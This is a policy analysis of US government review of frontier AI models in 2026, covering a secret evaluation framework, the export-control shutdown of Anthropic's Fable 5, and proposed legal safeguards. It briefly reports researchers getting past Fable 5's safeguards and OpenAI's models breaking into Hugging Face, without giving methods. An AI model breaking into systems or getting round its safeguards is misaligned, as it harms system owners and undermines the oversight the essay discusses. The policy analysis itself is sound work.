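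Finally, officials may want to hide the existence or outcome of a decision. Hackers could infer from news of a delay that a model is unusually good at something, or that it has found a flaw nobody has repaired. This justifies some weeks of silence, but only until the flaw is fixed or the model is on sale. The justification also ends quickly if the decision cuts off customers, because they will notice.

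Governments can treat these four things differently. Brad Carson, the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared AI with banking, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation (Rocco, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). The Federal Reserve's stress tests are an even closer comparison. The Fed tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession, and it publishes the scenarios, the minimum capital and each bank's results. For years it kept the details of its models secret, partly because banks could have adjusted their holdings to suit the models. In 2025 it proposed publishing the models too.

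### The framework from July to December

The order gave the agencies until August 1 to finish the tests and the framework. It classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft of the framework and sent back edits, according to a Politico report that Gioino (2026) cites in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, but wouldn't describe it or name anyone who had seen it.

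The next day, White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies involved in the process would learn the details.

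Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations. But some smaller firms attended on August 4, people at the meetings discussed open-source models, and the White House official had said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three labs.

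But the three labs saw the text while it could still change, which mattered more than attending the meeting and means the government consulted them. The government later dated the framework July 31, which suggests that in August it was only informing most of the others. This isn't certain, because Forlini's sources described the text they reviewed as a draft.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On August 3 five Democratic senators had sent the administration a letter with nine questions (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), including whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, how a company could rebut a finding, and how officials would tell an isolated trick for getting round a model's safeguards from an unacceptable danger. The senators also warned that unpredictable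 restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown researcher whom Gioino interviewed, thought price was the bigger attraction but agreed that unpredictability made things worse.

On September 9, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the other signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some passages, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own AI laws.

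The argument about entrenchment is plausible. A company that has read the framework can plan a release date around it, whereas a smaller rival that hasn't seen it can't. Outsiders can't tell how large the advantage is, because it depends on what the seven pages contain.

In October two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The administration could answer much of that without releasing the framework, by naming the companies that commented, listing the subjects of their edits and stating which edits it accepted. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unclear whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because it has its own testing institute.

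### The refusal and the reasons for it

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) stresses that the group wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for access, not the classified tests or thresholds.

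The two sides agreed in September on a narrower list of documents, but the government then declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest account of the refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site that read the letter and the index of documents. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages: the seven-page framework, a draft executive order from May, and 28 messages to AI labs about which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

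The administration's reasons for secrecy have changed. In August the White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This was at least consistent with the order, which doesn't require publication. By September the White House was arguing that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In October the government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and cited a law on sharing cyber threat information, the confidentiality of companies' customer lists, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice.

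Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Axios had expected the framework to cover how the government protects models from theft and from its own staff, and publishing those details could help thieves. Developers also have an ordinary commercial interest in keeping their customer lists private, and a voluntary scheme won't last if companies think officials will leak their secrets.

Other parts of the case look weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but an official had described the framework as unclassified in August, the day before staff took a group of companies through it. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but the 2009 executive order on classification requires a senior official to take part and forbids classifying anything to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. The exemption for internal advice is also hard to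 apply to a finished document that outsiders helped edit. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply that exemption to papers about water rights that the Interior Department had exchanged with Indian tribes, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests.

The government also said it couldn't separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is a strong claim, because the framework's time limits and eligibility rules are presumably in different sentences from its security procedures. In *Project Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a case about redactions in a letter from two senators, a federal court asked mainly whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. A judge who asked the same question about the framework would probably be more willing to protect a paragraph on testing than one on deadlines. Bot Mutiny found no ruling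 on the government's claims.

The index revealed more than any White House statement had. It showed the framework's title, length and date. The only document it listed on the scheme's legal authority was the draft order. It also showed that officials drew the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted, which suggests that an organisation may need to be a developer's customer to have much chance of early access.

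On December 3 officials met the companies that had signed the September safety accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and aim to have board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027. The White House statement that CNA summarised included nothing about releasing the framework.

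### De Mooy's five questions

Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, thinks reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. The day after the August meeting, De Mooy proposed judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

**What makes a model covered?** De Mooy would keep the technical details of the tests secret but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the NSA Director's procedure. Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold these, because the order's focus on advanced cyber capabilities is already public. A stronger, practical objection is that she wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether their model will face review, but nobody can measure the hacking ability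 of a model that doesn't exist yet. Her partial answer is a public screen, such as a computing-power threshold, followed by proper tests. She concedes that developers can stay under such a threshold, and that further training that uses little computing power can make a model more capable without crossing it. With a screen, most developers would still know that officials may want to see their model.

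**How long can a review last?** De Mooy argues that the limited release of GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had settled when the order's 30-day period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens at the end. She wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its grounds. The deadline can be public without disclosing anything about the tests. US export rules set a similar deadline for some encryption products. The company sends technical details to BIS and the NSA, and can normally ship after 30 days unless BIS objects. A dangerous model could be released because the testers were overworked, so releasing models by default requires enough testing staff.

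De Mooy put the number of organisations approved for access at roughly 100, with no published criteria. The reasons for keeping the names secret hardly apply to the criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. A rural hospital, for example, could then see whether it qualified and complain if officials ignored it.

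De Mooy wants the government to give a restricted developer a written explanation with narrow redactions, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. The case for secrecy is stronger here because the evidence may come from a spy or an intercepted message. But that supports redacting the evidence rather than withholding the whole explanation, and the *Hesai* ruling already requires something close to this for unclassified evidence. De Mooy goes too far when she calls these protections the minimum in every other field, including export controls. Congress exempted export controls from most of the APA, and a company that appeals a BIS decision normally appeals to the head of BIS rather than to a different authority.

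**What will the public be told?** She asks for yearly statistics on the models reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, and for prompt notice of any restriction. So few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one a statistic described. But American intelligence agencies publish yearly figures on their own surveillance, including 246,073 foreign targets under one major programme for 2022. Publishing the number of AI models the government tested seems fairly harmless by comparison.

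### Ways to consult under secrecy

An older case shows what outsiders can contribute when they see only part of the material. In 1975 the agency now called NIST proposed a national encryption standard that IBM had designed with advice from the NSA, and asked for public comments. It published the whole algorithm, but not the reasoning behind some of its tables of numbers. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that the 56-bit key was too short, because a rich government could build a machine to try every possible key. Other critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

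The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the secret part and in 1978 published a short unclassified summary that cleared the NSA of tampering. Many people stayed suspicious. Around 1990 academics discovered a method of attack that the tables resisted unusually well. An IBM designer later explained that the company had known of the method and kept quiet at the NSA's request. The critics had been wrong about the tables but right about the key. In 1998 a campaign group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

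Had the agency kept the key length secret too, nobody outside could have made the objection that turned out to be correct. Officials can use several methods to let people check at least part of a secret decision:

| Method | What it makes checkable | By whom | What outsiders still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside advisers | Whether the tests measure what they should | A few specialists | That the advisers are independent and officials listened |
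| Unclassified summary | Whether the reasons make sense and fit known facts | Anyone | That the summary matches the evidence |
| Report to congressional committees | Whether the scheme is lawful and treats companies alike | Members and their cleared staff | That members ask hard questions |
| Inspector general | Whether officials followed their own rules in particular cases | Investigators who can read the files | That the investigators are free to report |
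| Published threshold, classified methods | Whether the line is in a sensible place | Developers, researchers and rivals | That officials measure models accurately |
| Delayed publication | Whether earlier tests and decisions were right | Anyone, but later | Everything until then |

Cleared advisers are the only people on this list who can improve a secret test before officials use it. The Federation of American Scientists worries that the NSA Director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it, so nobody outside can catch his mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, check the standard, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and staff, and don't depend on money from developers. The Federation admits that the extra step takes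 time. Several of the centres also depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they are more independent of the industry than of the government.

Security-cleared people can also speak for a company that isn't allowed to see the evidence. British courts use special advocates, cleared lawyers who argue for the excluded side in closed hearings. Once advocates have read the secret material, they normally can't discuss it with the person they represent. That would be a serious problem in an AI case, where the developer's engineers may be the only people who could spot a technical mistake. A cleared engineer from the company would therefore often be more useful than a lawyer.

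An unclassified summary is easy to produce, but its value depends on whether it contains anything a reader could test. At the December 3 meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". People can learn from that roughly how worried to be, but an outside expert can do little more with it. A summary of a model review could at least include the date of the tests, the general kind of danger, whether a second team reproduced the result and how confident the testers were.

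Congressional committees can see almost everything, and the five senators sensibly suggested an unclassified reply with a classified annex. But members who read the annex can't discuss it with voters or with experts who lack clearance. Protect Democracy describes a case where Congress saw too little. The order's clearinghouse for software flaws, now called GOLD EAGLE, depends on legal protections that were due to expire on September 30, and an official had warned that the effort was "fundamentally challenged" without them. Congress therefore had to consider renewing the protections even though the administration hadn't published the clearinghouse's terms.

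Inspectors general are well suited to investigating favouritism, such as whether officials chose the trusted partners by the stated criteria, but only if such criteria exist. De Mooy would require the reviewing body to notify an inspector general or Congress whenever it missed a report, and would let the scheme lapse if it kept missing them. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so notifying both an inspector general and Congress would be safer.

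De Mooy models a published threshold on export control. The government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could check its obligations from its own design documents. The comparison is imperfect because a key length is exact, while hacking ability depends on the test, the tools the model can use and how long it runs. An AI threshold would therefore need a published description of the ability, with a few retired test tasks as examples.

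Those examples would come from delayed publication. People who find software flaws commonly give the manufacturer 90 days to fix them before publishing the details. An agency could likewise publish a set of tasks and the scores on them after replacing the tasks with new ones, which it would have to do regularly anyway as models improve. Protect Democracy points out that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Outside testers can now work on that kind of failure, but they don't know whether the government's framework includes tests for it.

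These methods collect people's views only if officials also ask questions. For the current framework, officials could publish the seven pages with the security procedures blacked out and take comments for 30 days. Hospitals could explain how much warning they need before repairing a flaw, without learning which flaw the NSA has in mind. Open-weight developers could explain how a private review period would work for a model that anyone can later download and alter. A cleared panel could comment on the tests over the same 30 days. Officials could then publish a log of the public arguments and an unclassified count of how many of the panel's recommendations they accepted.

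## Acting before there is time to consult

Officials can take comments for 30 days on a testing framework that is already running, but in June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's warning about the model. It had never before used them to cut off a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

The order covered two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying system. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic sold it to the public.

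### From release to restoration

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the company's own account of those weeks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting, add what officials and unnamed sources said. All times of day are Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
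|---|---|
| Tue, June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thu, June 11 | Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, warns officials that his researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies call officials that evening and the next morning |
| By midday Fri, June 12 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others meet to discuss the model |
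| Fri, from about noon | Officials contact Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has three calls with senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| Fri, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives Lutnick's is-informed letter |
| Fri, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all users |
| Mon, June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
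| Fri, June 26 | A second letter lets listed partners use Mythos 5 |
| Tue, June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| Wed, July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The first letter barred only foreign nationals, but that included people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the second letter, in which Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners". That letter left the block on Fable 5 in place, so ordinary American customers went without it for almost three weeks because of an order aimed at foreigners.

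### Whom officials consulted

Officials consulted fairly widely within the government for a process that took one day. Besides those at the meeting, NDTV lists BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, the White House staff secretary and a deputy chief of staff. An unnamed official told Politico that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and believed they showed a serious vulnerability.

None of these accounts mentions CAISI being involved before the letter went out. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original safeguards and Anthropic's improved ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already held that view of the original safeguards on June 12, officials missed an important opinion by not asking for it.

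It isn't clear whether officials asked for Amazon's opinion. Nolan reports that Jassy raised the problem on a call arranged to discuss something else, and that officials then sent him to Bessent. Politico's source said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Either way, Amazon has conflicting interests, because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models worried him, but the government restricted only Anthropic's. An official told Axios this was because other models hadn't reached the level of Mythos. The names of the other five companies, and what they told officials, are still unknown.

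There is no sign that officials consulted customers, allied governments or independent security researchers. A member of Parliament quoted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) said British hospitals had been using Fable 5. Independent experts would have been easy to find. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Most of them probably hadn't seen Amazon's report, and some of their employers may have wanted the models back. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

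### Last resort or ultimatum

Officials say they tried persuasion first. Presidential adviser David Sacks said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed controls when he refused. Another official called the controls a last resort after hours of requests. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who also blamed the company's reaction.

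People close to Anthropic say officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter didn't specify the concern.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Even on Anthropic's timing, the two sides talked for hours, since more than five hours passed between noon and the letter. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Amodei was able to argue that the flaw was narrow, but the calls were a poor hearing, however long they lasted, because he didn't know exactly what the government feared.

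The government had good reason not to take Anthropic's word. The company had just launched a product and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in playing down the flaw. But its main argument, that other companies' models could find the same software vulnerabilities, was easy to test. The NSA or CAISI could have tried one or two of those models on the Friday afternoon. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the shutdown denied attackers very little.

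Officials may have had another reason they couldn't share. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the flaw, though it was unclear what evidence there was. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company. A secret source would justify withholding the details, but it would be harder to justify not asking whether Anthropic's records showed any suspicious users.

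The government also had more than a day to prepare. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials several times about the planned release and that officials hadn't objected. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), another person told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 beforehand. No official has confirmed the approval in these accounts, but Anthropic said publicly that it had tested the safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute in the weeks before launch.

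Some of the government's worries were older. Nolan cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Amazon's warning was new and urgent, but officials could have discussed foreign access with Anthropic and the affected allies weeks earlier.

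### The two legal authorities

Lutnick's letter cited two powers. One was the interim controls provision in section 4817 of the export control law, which an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before. The other was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter named that risk but, according to Business Standard, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

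The letter went much further than the risk it named, because it applied to a nurse in Canada as well as to a Russian intelligence officer. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of the regulation unprecedented. Commerce could argue that a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade because foreign spies lie about where they live. That might justify restricting anonymous customers abroad, but it doesn't explain the ban on Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company could identify. The second letter exempted those employees from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later.

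A more basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not involve an export. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Fable 5's users type questions and receive answers without seeing the weights or source code. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release. BIS had also concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when it sent the letter.

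Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on its replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this, so access can transfer at least part of a model's ability. The essay responds that skilled people can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export of this kind. Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that particular answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models themselves and named no such items.

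Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The law firm takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is weak evidence against Commerce, since legislators also propose bills to confirm powers they think an agency already has. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence because they are the agency's own reading of its rules.

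### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that builds software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled. It claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers and that the model is "informational material" that Congress has protected. It also signalled that it would seek an injunction.

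No ruling in the case seems to have been reported by early December. The government's obvious defence is that the dispute ended when it lifted the controls. Legion could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because officials hadn't shown that they wouldn't put him back on it. Legion's argument is stronger because officials still talk about using the power. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said that export controls could rein in AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

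Legion would have more trouble claiming a right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision harmed them only indirectly. Legion, as a customer of a restricted developer, is in a similar position. Anthropic would have had a better claim, but it negotiated instead. If the court dismisses Legion's case because the controls have ended, the question of whether remote access is an export will remain unresolved until the next letter.

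### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government did not use a letter for the next model, GPT-5.6. *Leviathan Wakes*, by mtslive, reported that on June 25 the government asked OpenAI not to release the model to the public and wanted to approve each preview customer. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened the model to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework and on a repeatable process for later models.

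The requested delay was better for customers than the action against Fable 5, because nobody lost a service they already relied on. OpenAI could also prepare for it. But it is harder to judge how voluntary the delay was, since OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's model. Because this was a request, customers also had no order to challenge in court.

OpenAI later made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available (thezvi, *AI #176 Part 2*). Neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have explained what the model had to pass or who cleared it. On the day the preview began, Dean Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Ball works for OpenAI, so he isn't neutral, but the government could easily answer his complaint by publishing the requirements.

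Anthropic got its model back on terms it had also negotiated in private. According to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a letter from Lutnick reportedly states that the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic also promised officials computing power for their research and earlier access to its most capable models. Lutnick announced that the government had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), which sounds much more like licensing than the end of an emergency. Hoefer (2026) warned at the time in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a series of one-off actions can start to work as a rule before anyone has proposed one.

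### The argument from urgency

People who defend acting without consultation can point to how long the ordinary process takes. According to Mark and Scher, the White House takes up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule, the comment period lasts 30 to 180 days, and a second White House review takes up to 90 days. If both reviews take their full time, these steps last between seven months and a year, not counting the months staff spend drafting and answering comments. An agency that wants the same information from ten or more companies also needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

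AI models don't stay at the frontier for long. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that developers earn most of a model's profits in the few months after its release. A rule aimed at a particular model might therefore take effect after most customers have moved to the next one. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress should exempt AI regulators from parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. They think reckless AI development threatens the public far more than hurried rulemaking does.

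Export control officials already have much of that freedom, so their action in June 2026 is a small test of the proposal. The freedom let them act within a day, but it also let them restrict one company without publishing a standard or giving the company their evidence in writing. Mark and Scher wouldn't necessarily defend this, because they want Congress to grant the power clearly. They also take four licensing safeguards from free speech cases: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Lutnick's letter had no clear standard and made Anthropic apply for permission, and the export control law rules out most ordinary lawsuits.

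Advance warning can also defeat a measure. Courts have excused agencies from taking comments on fuel price rules because notice would have disrupted the market. The problem would be serious for a model whose weights anyone can download. If the government announced on Monday that it would ban the model on Friday, thousands of people would copy it on Monday night, and no later order could get the copies back. The problem is less serious for a model like Fable 5, which runs on computers belonging to the developer and its partners. Attackers could work faster for a few hours, but they would lose access when the developer switched it off. In either case, the risk is a reason not to warn the public, but rarely a reason to avoid consulting a cooperative developer, who has to carry out the order.

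The cost of a mistake depends partly on how quickly officials can correct it. Suppose a needless 19-day shutdown would cost customers 100 units, and officials think there is a 70% chance that the danger is real. A half-day test would settle the matter. (These numbers are invented.)

- If officials restrict the model and don't look again for 19 days, the expected cost of a needless shutdown is 30% of 100, or 30.
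- If they test first and leave the model running, the expected cost is 70% of whatever harm attackers do in half a day.
- If they restrict the model and test it immediately, a needless shutdown lasts half a day and costs about 2.6, so the expected cost is only 0.8.

Restricting and testing at once is the best choice here unless half a day of real attacks would do very little harm, about 1.1 units or less. The example somewhat overstates the case for this choice, because a hospital may suffer most of the damage in the first hour of a shutdown, and a quick test can be wrong. Still, the example suggests that officials facing a serious danger should usually act quickly and then begin consulting the same evening.

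That is roughly how critics answer the argument from urgency. An emergency is a reason to postpone consultation only until the model is offline. But officials may never get round to it. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. The agencies had asked for comments afterwards on 77 of them, but never responded to the comments on 26 of those. When they did respond, they often changed the rule, so late consultation can be worthwhile if someone makes the agency finish it.

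### Four emergency safeguards

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress could meet most of that standard with four requirements that wouldn't delay an order to block a model. Officials would have to make a written finding, notify Congress within 48 hours, let the order expire after 30 days unless they renewed it, and give the developer a quick appeal.

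American law already contains versions of all four. BIS itself can issue a temporary denial order, which lets it stop a company's exports without warning when officials think the company is about to break the rules. The order is much more carefully regulated than the letter Anthropic received.

| Measure | Written finding | Notice to Congress | Expiry | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Named a risk without supporting facts | None required | "Until further notice" | None specified; Anthropic could apply to Commerce for a licence |
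| BIS temporary denial order | Must describe the expected violation and explain the lack of warning | None required | Usually 180 days, renewable | An administrative law judge makes a recommendation, and the head of BIS decides |
| Emergency suspension of a pesticide | Must explain why there is no time for a hearing first | None required | 90 days, unless the agency starts to cancel the product's registration | A fast hearing on request |
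| Emergency order against a pilot's licence | Must find that safety requires immediate action | None required | None fixed | An independent board reviews the emergency finding within 5 days and the whole case within 60 |
| President sends troops into hostilities | Must explain the reasons and the legal authority | 48 hours | 60 days, with a possible 30 more, unless Congress approves | None |

Officials should explain in a written finding what the danger is, who tested the model and why a milder measure wouldn't work. Under that requirement, officials in June would have had to explain why they couldn't restrict only new customers or only hacking-related requests, and they might have had a good answer. If the evidence is secret, the developer can get an unclassified summary while a cleared member of its staff reads the rest.

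Notice to Congress creates a record outside the executive branch, but it won't stop a bad order by itself. Presidents have sent more than a hundred reports on the use of troops since 1973, and Congress has rarely forced a withdrawal. For an AI order, the notice should at least list whom officials consulted and whom they plan to consult next.

Expiry dates can also become a formality. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. To prevent this, Congress could require new test results for each renewal and a public comment period before the second renewal. A 30-day limit wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the controls lasted only 18 days.

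The appeal would have mattered more. If an independent board had to rule within five days, as one does for pilots, Anthropic could have appealed over the weekend and had an answer by about June 19. The board would have needed technical staff and access to secret evidence, and it might well have agreed with the NSA. Even then, it would have been useful for someone other than the original decision-makers to examine the evidence before the end of June.

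The government could avoid all four safeguards by making a request instead of issuing an order, as it did with GPT-5.6. A law should therefore treat a request to delay a release like an order once the developer agrees to it. The official would write down the reason, tell Congress and name an end date. One page of paperwork is a small burden when the request affects millions of people, though officials might object that it will discourage quick cooperation.

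### What the bills would require

Two bills in the current Congress fall far short of this. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the argument over remote access in the government's favour, at least for the controls it covers. But because it would amend the export control law, that law's exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act would presumably cover the new power too. BIS could then send a similar letter with a stronger legal basis and no new duty to explain it or let it expire.

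The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, takes almost the opposite approach. Developers of advanced models would have to take part in a testing programme that the Energy Department would run. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

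| Question | Remote Access Security Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| When does the government act? | Whenever BIS decides to control access | Mainly before deployment |
| Who is covered? | Providers of remote access to controlled items | All developers of advanced models |
| Does it set rules for emergency orders? | No | No |
| What does Congress receive? | Nothing new | A plan for permanent oversight, with later updates |
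| Does the power expire? | No | The programme ends after seven years |

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would do more to prevent another rushed Friday decision, because officials would have tested the model before anyone depended on it. But testing before release can miss flaws. Anthropic and the government had reportedly tested Fable 5 for weeks, and Amazon still found a flaw within two days. Congress would need to add the emergency safeguards to either bill for the cases that testing misses.

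## Assessing a finished process

A reviewer looking back at the action against Fable 5 knows things that officials didn't know on June 12, 2026, such as the results of Anthropic's later tests on rival models. A fair reviewer sets that knowledge aside and judges how well officials consulted given what they knew and how long they had. The eight questions below are a way to do this. Four cover authority, reasons, a hearing and a way to correct mistakes, which most accounts of legitimacy require. The others cover agencies, balance, influence, and secrecy or haste.

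### Eight questions and the evidence for them

Several of the examples come from the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, because the lawsuit over it made most of the file public. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is a good model for checking a process against its own paperwork.

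1. Was there legal authority? Read the statute that officials cited, and any earlier guidance on what it covers. Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute that could support compulsory licensing, as Just Security points out. The framework's legal footing therefore depends on developers being able to refuse, so a reviewer also needs to know what happened to any that did.
2. Did officials ask the relevant agencies in time to matter? Compare the dates of the agencies' comments with the date when someone first committed the government in public. In the Anthropic case, all but one of the supporting documents date from after Secretary Hegseth's public announcement, and the exception is a vendor's report written two days after he first threatened the company.
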